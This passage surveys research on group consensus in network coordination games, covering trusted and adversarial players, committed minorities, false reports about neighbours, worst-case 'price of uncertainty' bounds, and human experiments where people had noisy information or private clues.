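In some games, one, two or five regular players had an orange circle that showed their neighbours they were not adversaries. Theoretical work on networks had suggested that these trusted players would make agreement much easier. Over all the games, the number of trusted players made almost no difference. They helped when there were five adversaries and players could send messages (p < 0.05), but this was one of six combinations of adversary count and messaging. At least one of six such tests would be significant at this level by chance about a quarter of the time.

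The other players seem to have taken the circle into account. According to the fitted equations, a player with one trusted neighbour and four others gave the trusted one almost as much weight as three of the others combined when deciding whether to switch.

A better explanation is that trusted players knew no more than anyone else about the wider group or who the adversaries were, and they followed nearly the same switching rule as other regular players. An adversary could therefore mislead a trusted player, who would then mislead others. Hajaj and colleagues point out that the earlier theory usually assumes attackers cannot influence trusted members.

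The circle also did not show trusted players which colour to choose. If five of them are spread across a network, some may not be linked to the rest and may lead their neighbours to settle on a different colour. Hajaj and colleagues suggest that this is why five well-placed trusted players did worse than two in some of their simulations. In further simulations, having many trusted players tended to hurt groups of ten regular players but help groups of 30.

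### Where adversaries do most damage

In the experiment, the software placed adversaries at random. The researchers used their fitted equations to simulate more deliberate placements but did not test these on people. The simulated success rates were within 14 percentage points of the experimental ones, and the simulations ranked the conditions in the same order by average time. An error of 14 points is large compared with many of the effects, so the simulations are more useful for showing which placements are worse than how much worse they are.

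Adversaries did more damage when they were placed to have as many different neighbours as possible between them than when they were placed at random. Two adversaries placed this way made consensus rare on all three kinds of network, even if trusted players had first taken the positions that reached the most people. Having many links each is not enough, because two adversaries with the same neighbours would reach fewer players. The researchers tested no other placements, so some other arrangement might be worse still.

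A hub can bring many players to agreement, or mislead just as many if it is an adversary. In the simulations, networks with more pronounced hubs did better when there were few adversaries, but not when there were five. Two adversaries placed at random probably won't include one of the few hubs, but five are more likely to. Adding links helped with or without adversaries.

### Wanting one consensus or wanting none

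A committed minority succeeds only if it wins over the other players, while an adversary just has to keep the regular players from all being on the same colour at once before time runs out.

Suppose 20 regular players and five outsiders are all linked to one another. The regular players start with random colours and follow the majority rule, moving one at a time.

If the five outsiders are committed to red, the regular players always agree. They end on red if at least eight of them start on red, which happens in 87 per cent of random starts. Otherwise, they end on blue.

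Now suppose the outsiders are adversaries who always choose the colour that fewer regular players hold. With 12 regular players on red and 8 on blue, the adversaries choose blue. Each regular player on red then sees 11 others on red and 13 on blue, and wants to switch. When blue gets ahead, the adversaries move to red and the process reverses. If between 8 and 12 regular players start on red, as happens in 74 per cent of random starts, the regular players never agree.

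This requires adversaries who see everyone and react before the next regular player moves. The adversaries in the experiment saw only their neighbours and were less consistent, so one colour could build up a lead too large for them to reverse. Adversaries like these may only delay agreement, but if there is a deadline, delaying agreement past it is enough for them to succeed.

Committed players can speed up agreement, especially where it would otherwise stall. In the two gridlocked triangles, for example, fixing player 5 on red ends the gridlock, while an adversary in the same position would stay on blue and keep it going. Centola and colleagues used commitment this way in two of their trials. The planted players all entered one name from the start to help the group settle sooner, and later switched to a different name to overturn the convention. The researchers did not measure how much time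 the early commitment saved.

A committed minority too small to change the group's choice still lowers the other players' earnings. When 21 per cent of the group is committed to the new name, a player who keeps the old one meets a committed player in about one encounter in five. Average earnings fall from 10 cents per encounter to about 6, although nearly all the ordinary players still agree with one another.

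Two committed minorities can block each other even though each wants a consensus. In the model from *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, one side can tip the population if the other side's committed share is below a critical size. The extra commitment it needs shrinks as the other side's share approaches that size. If the other side's share is above the critical size, there is no tipping point, and each additional committed player brings only a small gain.

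## What do false reports about neighbours do to best responders in theory?

Edge noise changes only what players see, so it alters a best responder's choice only if enough false reports favour the same action to reverse the local majority. The chance of this depends mainly on how evenly the neighbours are split.

### The chance of seeing the wrong majority

Suppose a player has five neighbours, and each report about a neighbour is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If three neighbours are red and two are blue, the player sees a blue majority whenever there are more false reports about red neighbours than about blue ones. The probability of this is

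0.81 × 0.271 + 0.18 × 0.028 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.225

The three products cover the cases of zero, one and two false reports about the blue neighbours. In each, the first number is the probability of that case and the second is the probability of a larger number of false reports about the red neighbours. The same method works for the other splits:

| True split of the five neighbours | Sees the wrong majority (10 per cent edge noise) | Chooses the wrong colour (log-linear learning, β = 1) |
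|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 22 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 4 to 1 | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 5 to 0 | 0.9 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

The last column shows that edge noise can produce almost the same pattern of choices as choice noise. Someone who recorded only this player's choices would have trouble telling whether the player misread the neighbours or read them correctly and then chose the wrong action by mistake.

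More neighbours protect a player from misreading the majority when those neighbours agree, but not when they are nearly split. With 15 neighbours who all agree, the player sees the wrong majority only about once in 30,000 looks. With 15 neighbours split eight to seven, it happens 35 per cent of the time, because more reports could be false and the true margin is still only one. More noise raises the risk by a larger factor for players who had been safe. If the error rate for the player with five neighbours doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of misreading a 3–2 split rises from 22 to 35 per cent, while the chance of misreading a unanimous neighbourhood rises almost sevenfold, to 5.8 per cent.

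### Slower progress, then lapses from consensus

Noise slows a group down while it is still divided, because close splits are common then. With an error rate of q, the lead that players see is on average 1 − 2q times the true lead. At 10 per cent noise, a 60–40 split looks like 58–42 on average.

Noise causes little delay if players have many neighbours. In a rough calculation by Goel and Sah, it reduces the factor by which a lead grows each round from about √d to about (1 − 2q)√d, where d is the number of neighbours and q is the noise level. With 100 neighbours and 10 per cent noise, a lead grows eightfold per round instead of tenfold. The delay is more noticeable with only five neighbours. If they still resemble a random sample of the group, the same noise reduces the growth of a small lead from a factor of almost 1.9 per round to 1.5, so a tenfold increase takes nearly six rounds instead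 of just under four.

Missing reports are less of a problem than false ones, because the reports that arrive are true. Tamir, Livshits and Shadmi (2021), in *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication*, studied a large complete network in which messages go missing at random. They proved that the majority rule still almost always reaches consensus within three rounds, or within one if the initial lead is large enough.

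False reports can still mislead players after a group has agreed. If everyone is red and has five neighbours, each player has a 0.9 per cent chance of seeing a blue majority at each revision. In a full round of revisions, the chance that at least one player is misled is 16 per cent in a group of 20 and 58 per cent in a group of 100. In a group of 1,000, about nine players are misled per round on average. Large groups under constant noise therefore spend most of their time near consensus rather than at it, unless players have many neighbours. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) similarly reports that best responders with choice noise, who sometimes choose by mistake, never settle entirely on one option in a coordination game.

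Most of these lapses correct themselves. A misled player who turns blue still has five red neighbours and, if the errors are new at each revision, has a 99 per cent chance of going back to red at the next one. Until then, each of those neighbours has one blue neighbour and four red ones, so its chance of error rises from 0.9 to 4.7 per cent.

### How long an error lasts

So far, each observation of a neighbour has had a separate chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the false links are fixed at the start of the game and always show the opposite colour. A group can then stay in consensus forever unless some player has at least three false links out of five, because that player would always see a majority against the consensus. Of groups of 20, 84 per cent contain no such player, and the other 16 per cent can never hold a consensus.

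If errors are redrawn each round, each group of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of losing consensus at least once in ten rounds, but most breaks are brief. The same error rate can therefore produce permanent dissent in a few groups or occasional dissent in many, depending on how long the errors last.

When everyone else chooses the same colour, a player with mostly false links chooses the other one. A stubborn agent may also hold out against a consensus, but fixing the misled player's links would end the dissent, whereas better information has no effect on a stubborn agent.

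An error that lasts long enough to cause a real switch can have effects that outlive it. Take the two linked triangles, with all six players on red, and suppose that the following players revise in turn:

1. Player 3 sees two of three red neighbours as blue, and switches to blue.
2. Player 1 correctly sees that player 3 is blue, wrongly sees player 2 as blue, and switches too.
3. Player 2 sees two blue neighbours, correctly, and follows.

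The first triangle is now blue and the second is red, which is a gridlock. Three false reports, none of them to player 2, caused it, and it persists even if every later report is accurate.

If each error lasts for only one look, the probability of this sequence, given that order of moves, is about 0.2 per cent. But if player 3 keeps receiving false reports, player 3 stays blue and the other two have more chances to err. Each of them now needs one false report to switch, not two, which raises the chance of switching from 1 to 9 per cent per revision. Over ten revisions between them, the chance that at least one turns blue is 61 per cent.

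In a large group, a single real switch can matter even more if the colours are evenly split. Sah and Sawhney (2021), in *Majority Dynamics*, studied simultaneous majority updating on dense random graphs, where each pair of players has a link with probability p. If one colour starts with a small lead of Δ players, its chance of winning over the whole group is approximately

Φ(Δ × √(2p / (π(1 − p))))

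where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When p is one half, one player who switches from an exactly even split creates a lead of two, and that colour then wins about 94 per cent of the time, however large the group. Tran and Vu had earlier called this the "power of few" in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019), where their example involved recolouring six players.

Even a few temporary switches can overturn a consensus. Berger (2018), in *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size*, proved that there are arbitrarily large graphs on which 18 players of one colour eventually convert everyone else under the majority rule. These players are not stubborn and can change colour like anyone else. A one-off error that misled exactly those 18 at the same moment could therefore convert the whole population, though only on a specially built graph.

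Random errors rarely line up like this. Near an even split, they mislead players in both directions and largely cancel out. Coordinated errors could do much more damage, and a separate line of theory studies how much more.

### The price of uncertainty

In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009) introduced a measure of how far small errors can push a game away from a good state. In the network coordination game, the cost of a state is the number of disagreeing links. Players may misjudge their own costs by a factor of at most 1 + ε. An adversary chooses the errors and decides who moves next. The price of uncertainty is the largest factor by which the cost can rise, over all graphs with n players, all starting states and all sequences of moves.

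In the version used by Bai and Sun (2026), in *The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus*, a player can make a harmful switch if

(1 + ε) × (disagreeing neighbours) ≥ (agreeing neighbours)

With ε = 0.1, a player with 10 disagreeing neighbours and 11 agreeing ones may count the 10 as 11 and switch, since the adversary can break the resulting tie. The switch adds one disagreeing link. In the original version, both counts can be wrong, which makes harmful switches somewhat easier but does not change how the results scale with n and ε.

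A 10 per cent error of this kind cannot cause a harmful switch by a player with five neighbours split 3–2, since that would require ε to be at least 0.5, whereas 10 per cent edge noise misleads the same player 22 per cent of the time. A player whose neighbours all agree is safe at any ε, because any multiple of zero is zero. These errors can therefore never break a consensus and only make existing disagreement worse.

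The measure is also a poor guide to how close a group is to consensus. In gridlock, the two linked triangles have only one disagreeing link, the fewest possible without consensus, although the group is evenly divided. A state with many disagreeing links may be easy to leave once players receive correct reports about their neighbours.

Three sets of results have narrowed down the price for games in which every link counts equally. The second comes from 2011 work by Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich, and Ehrlich's *Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization* (2016) gives the full proofs. The figures in the last column ignore constant factors.

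| Result | At least of order | At most of order | Range for a million players, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | nε | n² | 100,000 to 1 trillion |
| Ehrlich | n²ε³ | n²ε | 1 billion to 100 billion |
| Bai and Sun | n²ε² | n²ε² | 10 billion |

The n² limit in the first row is the number of links a graph can have. Ehrlich's upper limit holds because no harmful switch is possible until some player has about 1/(2ε) disagreeing neighbours. A cost that starts at or above that level and cannot exceed order n² can grow by at most a factor of order n²ε.

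Bai and Sun closed the remaining gap for ε at least of order n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million players. In that range, the price is known to be of order n²ε². Their lower bound also holds for smaller ε, down to order n^(−1/2) apart from logarithmic factors, but they proved the upper bound only for the larger range.

### How small errors snowball

The graphs used to prove the lower bounds consist of layers, each slightly larger than the one before. Each player is linked to everyone in the adjacent layers and to nobody in their own. A small example has five layers, with 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 players, and ε = 0.1.

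Suppose the first layer is red and the others are blue, so there are 30 × 31 = 930 disagreeing links. Each player in the second layer has 30 red neighbours and 32 blue ones, and ought to stay blue. But if a player counts the 30 red neighbours as 33, red looks better. Once all 31 players in this layer have made this mistake and switched to red, the disagreeing links are the 992 between the second and third layers. Each player in the third layer then has 31 red neighbours and 33 blue ones, so overcounting the red neighbours by three again makes red look better.

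A single wave of switches like this raises the cost only slowly. The larger increase comes from sending several waves, each stopping one layer earlier than the last. Suppose for now that the adversary can change the first layer's colour at will:

| Colours of layers 1 to 5 | Disagreeing links |
|---|---|
| R B B B B (start) | 930 |
| R R R R B | 1,122 |
| B B B R B | 2,178 |
| R R B R B | 3,170 |
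| B R B R B | 4,100 |

At the end, every link joins two players who chose different actions. With more players, each layer can be about 1 + ε/2 times as large as the one before, until the last has on the order of εn players. The final number of links between players who disagree is then of order εn².

To get a high price, the adversary must reach this state from very little disagreement. Ehrlich's construction starts with about 1/ε² disagreeing links. Bai and Sun start with only about 1/ε and reach final disagreement of the same order, so their bound is larger by a factor of 1/ε.

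With ε = 0.1, the start-up sequence begins with ten red players who are all neighbours of one blue player. That player also has 11 blue neighbours in the next layer, so it switches to red if it counts its ten red neighbours as 11. Each of the 11 then has one red neighbour behind and one blue neighbour ahead, a tie that lets them switch without any error. The next single player has 11 red neighbours and 12 blue ones, and the process continues. Once the wide layers reach 20 players, the narrow layers between them double from one player to two, and the cycle repeats. Eventually there are two layers of ten, and all 100 links between them join players of different colours.

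The start-up sequence also provides a layer that the adversary can flip back and forth. Each player in this layer has ten neighbours who will stay red, ten who will stay blue, and one link onward. Whatever colour the player holds, at least ten neighbours disagree and at most 11 agree, so a 10 per cent miscount can always make the player switch. Further layers then build up from this one to the size needed for the waves.

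### Why the damage cannot grow faster

Bai and Sun give an example in which a small set of players can add many disagreeing links. This rules out the natural way to prove an upper limit, which would be to show that each small set can add only a few. In the example, a red player V has 10 blue neighbours and 11 red ones. All the blue neighbours have a second neighbour, B, who is blue, and all the red ones have a second neighbour, R, who is red.

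V miscounts and turns blue. One of V's red neighbours is now tied between V and R, and switches to blue. V again has 10 disagreeing neighbours and 11 agreeing ones, so it can miscount again and turn red. A blue neighbour, now tied between V and B, then switches to red. V keeps switching until all 21 neighbours have switched once. The number of disagreeing links rises from 10 to 31 among only 24 players.

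The proof instead uses the order in which players first switch. When a player who started with no disagreeing neighbours is about to switch for the first time, all of that player's disagreeing links must lead to people who had some disagreement at the start or have already switched. If the player has z links to these people, at most (1 + ε)z links can lead to everyone else, because otherwise even the largest allowed error would not make the player switch.

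With ε = 0.1, a player with 20 links back to this earlier set can have at most 22 links forward. The graph can reach players with thousands of links only through a long sequence of players whose link counts rise gradually. Each player's forward links must also go to different players, so they cannot all help the same later player. Bai and Sun track both the total number of forward links and how evenly they are spread. Since there are only n players, these two quantities limit how far the build-up can go.

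### Chosen errors and random errors

These bounds do not predict the effect of random noise. In the five-layer example, all 31 players in the second layer have to make the same mistake. If each report were instead wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, only about nine of them would switch when they first revised. A player in the third layer would then have about nine red neighbours and 55 blue ones, and would almost never misread that as a red majority, so the wave would die out at once.

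The example also relies on the adversary's control over who moves. In its final state, every player disagrees with every neighbour, so anyone allowed to revise would want to switch, and the state lasts only because nobody gets a turn. The construction in Ehrlich doesn't need this control because it alternates colours in blocks of two layers. Nearly every player then has one neighbouring layer of each colour, and a small miscount can keep them from switching. The lower bound of n²ε³ therefore holds even if the adversary controls only the errors. Bai and Sun believe that their higher bound would also hold in this case, but leave this for future work.

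Balcan and colleagues showed that having players move in random order limits the expected damage in many congestion games, where players compete for resources such as roads. But in coordination games where some links count for more than others, the damage can still be a factor of at least (1 + ε)^(n/2 − 1), which is about 107 with 100 players and ε = 0.1. In this result, the order is random but an adversary still chooses the errors.

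Balcan and colleagues left open how much the bounds would improve if the errors were random. Some results for related models are encouraging. For instance, *Consensus Needs Broadcast in Noiseless Models but can be Exponentially Easier* (2018) shows that when players sample others at random, majorities of large enough samples can overcome independent errors. The worst-case bounds matter little for the networks used in experiments. With ε = 0.1, only a player with at least 21 neighbours can make a harmful switch, and few laboratory players have that many.

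## What happened when people were given false or noisy information?

In the experiment by Jones and Christakis, false reports on fewer than one link in ten cut the number of groups that reached consensus by more than half. People seem to be more easily disrupted by false reports than players who always follow the majority of their neighbours. When a handful of neighbours all agree, such players rarely misread their choice, even if one report in ten is false.

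### Two factions and a few false links

The researchers recruited 3,456 people through the online service Prolific and formed 216 groups of 16. Each group had two factions of eight that preferred opposite colours. If everyone agreed within five minutes, players earned $1.25 for their preferred colour or $0.75 for the other one, plus a speed bonus that fell from $1 to zero by the deadline.

Every group had the same network. Each player had four neighbours, at least three of them in the player's own faction. One randomly chosen player in each faction carried the label "leader" but had no extra powers and no better view of the network. The researchers placed the two leaders between one and four links apart.

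Every 15 seconds, the software redrew which links were false. Each direction of a link had a 0, 5 or 10 per cent chance of being false, depending on the setting. A false link showed the opposite colour until the next draw. Links to and from the leaders were exempt, so about 48 of the 64 one-way links could be false. At the highest setting, about five of them were false at any moment. The researchers did not tell players that reports could be false.

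The table gives the number of groups that reached consensus, out of 18 for each combination:

| Links between the leaders | No noise | 5 per cent noise | 10 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| All groups (out of 72) | 24 | 18 | 9 |

As noise increased, the success rate fell from 33 per cent to 25 and then to 12.5. In the regression by Jones and Christakis, 10 per cent noise lowered the chance of consensus by about 21 percentage points (p = 0.003). The evidence for the overall trend is good, but the first drop, from 24 successful groups to 18, could easily be due to chance on its own.

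The published hazard ratio for noise, 0.0000267, is for a rise from no false reports to only false ones. For 10 per cent noise it is

0.0000267^0.1 ≈ 0.35

Groups with 10 per cent noise reached consensus at about a third of the rate of groups without noise. Groups with 5 per cent noise reached it at about 59 per cent of the rate without noise.

Jones and Christakis also conclude that the groups that did succeed took longer when there was noise. The hazard ratio is weak evidence for this, because it also falls when fewer groups finish at all. If a group's chance of finishing stayed constant throughout the five minutes, the success rates alone would give a ratio of

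ln(1 − 9/72) / ln(1 − 24/72) ≈ 0.33

This is almost the same as the ratio from the full analysis, so the extra failures could account for nearly all of it.

### Why so few errors did so much harm

If the players on this network had all followed majority rule, noise could only have helped them. Each faction was a cohesive group that began on its own colour, so without false reports they would have stayed in gridlock for the full five minutes. Randomness had helped groups in an earlier colouring experiment, so Jones and Christakis thought it plausible that noise would help people too, by misleading partisans into compromising.

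But many players were already compromising, spending over 10 per cent of their time on the less-liked colour when just one neighbour was on it. Among ordinary players who could not see their leader and were in the same kind of network position as a leader, this rose to 47 per cent with three such neighbours and 61 per cent with four. They were responding to each additional neighbour, not only to the majority.

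The noise was probably so harmful because one apparent supporter may be enough to make a partisan who has reluctantly given up the preferred colour switch back to it. With 10 per cent noise, a player whose four neighbours agree has only a 0.4 per cent chance of seeing a majority for the other colour, but a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one who falsely appears to disagree. Consensus required all 16 players to be on one colour at the same time, so a single relapse could prevent it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

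### Leaders in name only

Groups reached consensus in 9, 11, 17 and 14 of 54 games as the distance between leaders rose from one link to four. Jones and Christakis estimate that each extra link raised the chance of consensus by 3.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). That p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 point lower to 9 points higher per link. The data do not support the idea that leaders should be close together, but they are consistent with a sizeable benefit from keeping them apart.

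Giese and colleagues also found that in groups of seven with a single partisan, the partisan's position predicted neither which colour won (p = 0.97) nor how fast the group agreed (p = 0.51). They had only 72 such groups, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Position did matter in their groups with two opposed partisans.

The label "leader" changed how people behaved, mostly by making them more willing to give way. With three neighbours on the less-liked colour, leaders held that colour 57 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary players in matching positions. With four such neighbours, the figures were 77 and 61 per cent. Followers also gave their leader's choice extra weight:

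| Neighbours on the follower's less-liked colour | Time on that colour if the leader is not among them | Time on that colour if the leader is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 2 | 30 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 3 | 45 per cent | 57 per cent |

The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and noise complicates them. Leaders always saw their neighbours' colours correctly, but in two thirds of the games ordinary players sometimes did not. If the analysis counted neighbours' true colours, ordinary players would seem less responsive than they were, because some of the colours on their screens were wrong. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for up to a quarter of the gap between leaders and others, and somewhat less of the gaps in the table, so the label itself probably had an effect.

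### What the experiment leaves open

All 216 groups used the same network, which had two tightly knit factions with few links between them. Groups with more links between factions might cope better or worse with false reports.

Because every group also included players with opposed preferences, the experiment cannot show how much noise would harm players who are indifferent between the colours, or whether noise does more damage when players already have a reason to hold out. The low success rate without noise suggests that the task was already hard.

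Because the leaders were exempt from noise, a quarter of the one-way links were always accurate. Jones and Christakis exempted the leaders to maximize their influence, and suggest that distance between leaders might matter more if noise affected them too.

Players did not know about the noise in any condition. A player who knew might sensibly ignore a lone dissenter, which would help the group, but might also dismiss a real dissenter or use the possibility of error as an excuse to keep a preferred colour. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

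The software also drew each error separately, so a player's neighbours rarely saw the same false report. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) compared separate errors with shared ones in a different task. In groups of four, 600 people estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. They saw the other members' previous estimates and a thermometer, which was accurate although the instructions said it might not be. In some groups, the software altered the estimates people saw from others separately for each viewer. In other groups, it altered an estimate once, before anyone saw it, so several people could see the same wrong number. The errors were at most five units in both cases.

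Groups with shared errors spent 21.7 per cent of rounds in close agreement on a wrong temperature, compared with 10.0 per cent for groups with separate errors (p = 0.016). People gave the other members' estimates almost exactly the same weight under both kinds of error. Shared errors probably led to more agreement on wrong temperatures because they pushed everyone the same way, while separate errors tended to cancel out. Groups with no errors were in between, at 16.2 per cent, and the difference between them and the groups with shared errors could be due to chance (p = 0.28).

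Errors in estimating a temperature loosely resemble the two kinds of noise in coordination games, with separate errors resembling edge noise and shared errors resembling choice noise. The tasks differ, however, because agreeing on a wrong temperature is a failure.

### Misled about others or misled about the world

A player who sees every neighbour's colour accurately can still reasonably hold out if they have a noisy private signal, or clue, about which colour is correct. A false report about a neighbour is different because it misleads the player about that neighbour's colour.

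In the plain game with pairwise payoffs, a false report might hide from a player who chose blue that two of their three neighbours are red. Once the player sees the true colours, they have no reason to stay on blue.

Now suppose that one colour is correct, that each player has a clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and that the neighbours have just chosen the colours their own clues favoured. If the player's clue is blue, there are two clues for red and two for blue. The odds that red is correct are

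(0.6 / 0.4)^(red clues − blue clues) = 1.5^0 = 1

The colours are equally likely to be correct, so a player who wants to be right has no reason to follow the majority of their neighbours. One more red neighbour would raise the odds for red only to 1.5 to 1.

Later choices are harder to interpret, because players may be copying one another. Suppose five players are all linked, three with blue clues and two with red. If the two with red clues switch to match the majority, each player sees four neighbours on blue. A player with a blue clue who takes each neighbour's choice as a separate clue would count five for blue, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1. But the group has three clues for blue and two for red, which gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. Local agreement can therefore make a small group much more confident than its information justifies.

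### Searching for the correct colour

Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, gave noisy clues to 415 high-school students and 265 undergraduates in Los Angeles. In each round, a computer picked red or blue as the correct colour and gave 60 per cent of the players the right clue and 40 per cent the wrong one. The researchers told players only that more people would get the right clue than the wrong one. Players could change colour as often as they liked for 60, 75 or 90 seconds, with more time for larger groups, and saw only their neighbours' choices. If all the players held the correct colour at the same time, the round ended and each earned 50 cents. Agreement on the wrong colour earned nothing and did not end the round.

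Each group played 16 rounds. The researchers varied whether players had more or fewer neighbours, and whether the wrong clues were spread evenly or concentrated in one or two small parts of the network. The success rates were:

| Players in the group | High-school students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 15 | 21 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 20 | not tested | about 21 per cent (estimate) |

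The figure for groups of 20 comes from the researchers' fitted regression, which closely matches the undergraduates' other two rates. Success depends on every player, so the rate should fall somewhat as groups grow. But the undergraduates' rate fell steeply from 15 players to 20, despite the extra time.

Brocas and Carrillo name both concentrating the wrong clues and having fewer neighbours as causes of failure, but the first had a statistically significant effect only on the undergraduates and the second only on the high-school students. Undergraduate groups of 20 succeeded in 45 per cent of rounds with more neighbours and evenly spread clues, but in only 5 per cent with fewer neighbours and concentrated clues.

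### Small pockets of agreement

Brocas and Carrillo give an example of how a group of 20 can get stuck. The network has four clusters of five players, and each player has three neighbours. If two adjacent clusters choose red and the other two choose blue, eight of the ten red players see only red, and the other two see two red neighbours and one blue. The blue side is the same, so no player sees a majority for the other colour. This is the same gridlock as in the two linked triangles, except that here one side is wrong and has no local evidence of it.

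A few obstinate individuals do not seem to have caused most of the failures. In the undergraduates' failed rounds, the share of players on the correct colour peaked at 65 to 70 per cent on average and ended close to half. If only one or two holdouts had prevented consensus, the peak would have been close to 100 per cent. The final average is less useful because it could come from a mixture of rounds that ended almost entirely right and almost entirely wrong.

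Players in a pocket could learn something from the clock. If all their neighbours agreed with them but the round had not ended, either someone elsewhere was wrong or their own neighbourhood was. The researchers think undergraduates considered that their own neighbourhood might be wrong more often than high-school students did. In groups of ten, the undergraduates all settled on the wrong colour but later left it in 32 per cent of rounds, and stayed on it until time ran out in only 1 per cent. For the high-school students, the figures were 18 and 8 per cent. In a plain coordination game, all of these rounds would have counted as successes as soon as everyone agreed.

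Undergraduates also followed their clues more often on the first move, choosing the clue's colour 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for high-school students. If players departed from their clues at random, about 58 per cent of the undergraduates' first choices would be correct, compared with 53 per cent of the high-school students'. In a group of ten, the correct colour would then start with an average lead of 1.7 players among undergraduates and about half a player among high-school students. By following their own clues less often, the high-school students may have given their neighbours little to learn from.

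Brocas and Carrillo suggest that the undergraduates were more strategically sophisticated than the high-school students, or mature enough to accept that they might be wrong. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from other differences between the groups. The undergraduates were older, attended a selective university and played in its laboratory, while the high-school students played on tablets in a classroom.

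In both populations, a wrong clue had only a modest lasting effect. Undergraduates ended on the correct colour in 84 per cent of rounds after a wrong clue and 88 per cent after a right one. For high-school students, the figures were 52 and 62 per cent.

### Holding out for too long

Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that people gave much more weight to their own clues. Groups of 18 played a total of 410 games, each on one of seven networks. Each player received a clue that was right 70 per cent of the time, then guessed which colour was correct in round after round, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses. The researchers paid players for one randomly chosen round, giving $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one, with no reward for agreeing.

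In the first round, 92 per cent of guesses matched the player's clue. In the second, players could do best by following the majority of the first-round guesses they had seen, including their own. Players already in that majority almost always kept their guess, but only 35 to 62 per cent of those in the minority switched, depending on the network.

The highest of these rates came from the complete network, where everyone saw all 18 guesses. Even there, more than a third of the minority kept a guess that most of the group contradicted. Suppose the split is 13 to 5 and everyone has followed their clue. The odds that the 13 are right are

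(0.7 / 0.3)^(13 − 5) ≈ 880 to 1

A private clue can justify staying in the minority when the count is close, but not when it is this lopsided. Players did switch more often when the minority was smaller, so they took some account of the evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a meta-study in which people also followed their private information more often than they should have, and describes other work in which this happened only when the private signal conflicted with others' choices.

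A few players kept to their initial clue for an entire game. Agranov and colleagues put the rate at 3 to 16 per cent. These players had the same effect on their neighbours as stubborn agents, though nobody had told or paid them to hold out.

The payments may be one reason wrong clues mattered less in the Los Angeles experiment. There, a player who held out cost everyone money, including themselves, unless the rest of the group adopted that player's choice. In the groups of 18, a player who followed the clue and turned out to be right earned the full $20 whatever the others did. The experiments also differed in their networks, participants and timing, so this comparison is only suggestive.

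From the third round, some players could do better by copying one well-placed neighbour. In a star network, for example, the central player sees everyone's first guess and can report the majority in the second round. Players who agreed with such a neighbour nearly always kept their guess, but those who disagreed copied the neighbour only 21 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the network and their position in it.

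Some distrust was reasonable, since central players were also slow to abandon their own clues. To check whether this justified so little copying, Agranov and colleagues used the rate at which central players had failed to switch, and calculated that copying was still the better choice in almost every case.

The researchers then repeated earlier games without giving the central player a clue. In this network, nine players were all linked to one another, and one of them, the "gatekeeper", was also the only neighbour of each of the nine players outside this group. Everyone else received the same clues as before, and the researchers told all the players that the gatekeeper had none.

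Gatekeepers whose first guess was in the minority now switched 90 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent (p = 0.015). Players who disagreed with the gatekeeper also became more willing to follow, particularly those with no other neighbour. The share of games in which most players ended with a wrong guess fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the share in which everyone ended with the right guess rose from 12 to 19 per cent. The new sessions took place online with students from Ohio State University, while the original sessions were held in laboratories at other universities, so part of the change may reflect the different participants or setting.

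## When does randomness help a group agree?

False reports and misleading clues mostly harmed the groups in these experiments, but random departures from best response can free a group from gridlock. Nobody in gridlock gains by being the first to switch, so best response alone never ends it.

The standard model of such departures is log-linear learning, in which mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose the player more points. When a player revises its choice between two colours, the probability that it picks the one earning d points less is 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where β is the rationality parameter. A higher β means fewer mistakes, and at β = 0 the player picks at random. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) credits the economist Lawrence Blume with introducing the rule.

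### The way out of the two triangles

Take the two linked triangles in gridlock, with players 1, 2 and 3 on red, players 4, 5 and 6 on blue, and a link between players 3 and 4. The cheapest way out has three steps:

1. Player 3 switches to blue by mistake. This costs one matching neighbour, so it has probability 1/(1 + e^β) when player 3 revises, which is 12 per cent at β = 2 and 2 per cent at β = 4.
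2. Player 1 now has one red neighbour and one blue one, and picks blue half the time.
3. Player 2 now has two blue neighbours, and gains two points by following.

Player 4 can start the same process in the other direction. A first mistake by any of the other four players would lose that player two matches, so it is much rarer.

The first mistake often comes to nothing, because player 3 may return to red before anyone follows. When β is large, about 40 per cent of these mistakes lead to consensus. The table gives the average number of revisions, by randomly chosen players, before the group first agrees, and the share of time it spends in agreement if play never stops:

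| β | Chance of the cheapest mistake | Revisions from gridlock to first consensus | Long-run share of time in consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 74 | 3 per cent |
| 1 | 27 per cent | 34 | 37 per cent |
| 2 | 12 per cent | 62 | 79 per cent |
| 4 | 1.8 per cent | 413 | 98 per cent |

Players at β = 1 agree faster than players who toss coins, and about 12 times as fast as players at β = 4. The best amount of randomness also depends on what counts as success. β = 1 is the best of these four values if the game ends at the first moment of agreement, as in most of the experiments, but it is a poor choice if the agreement has to last.

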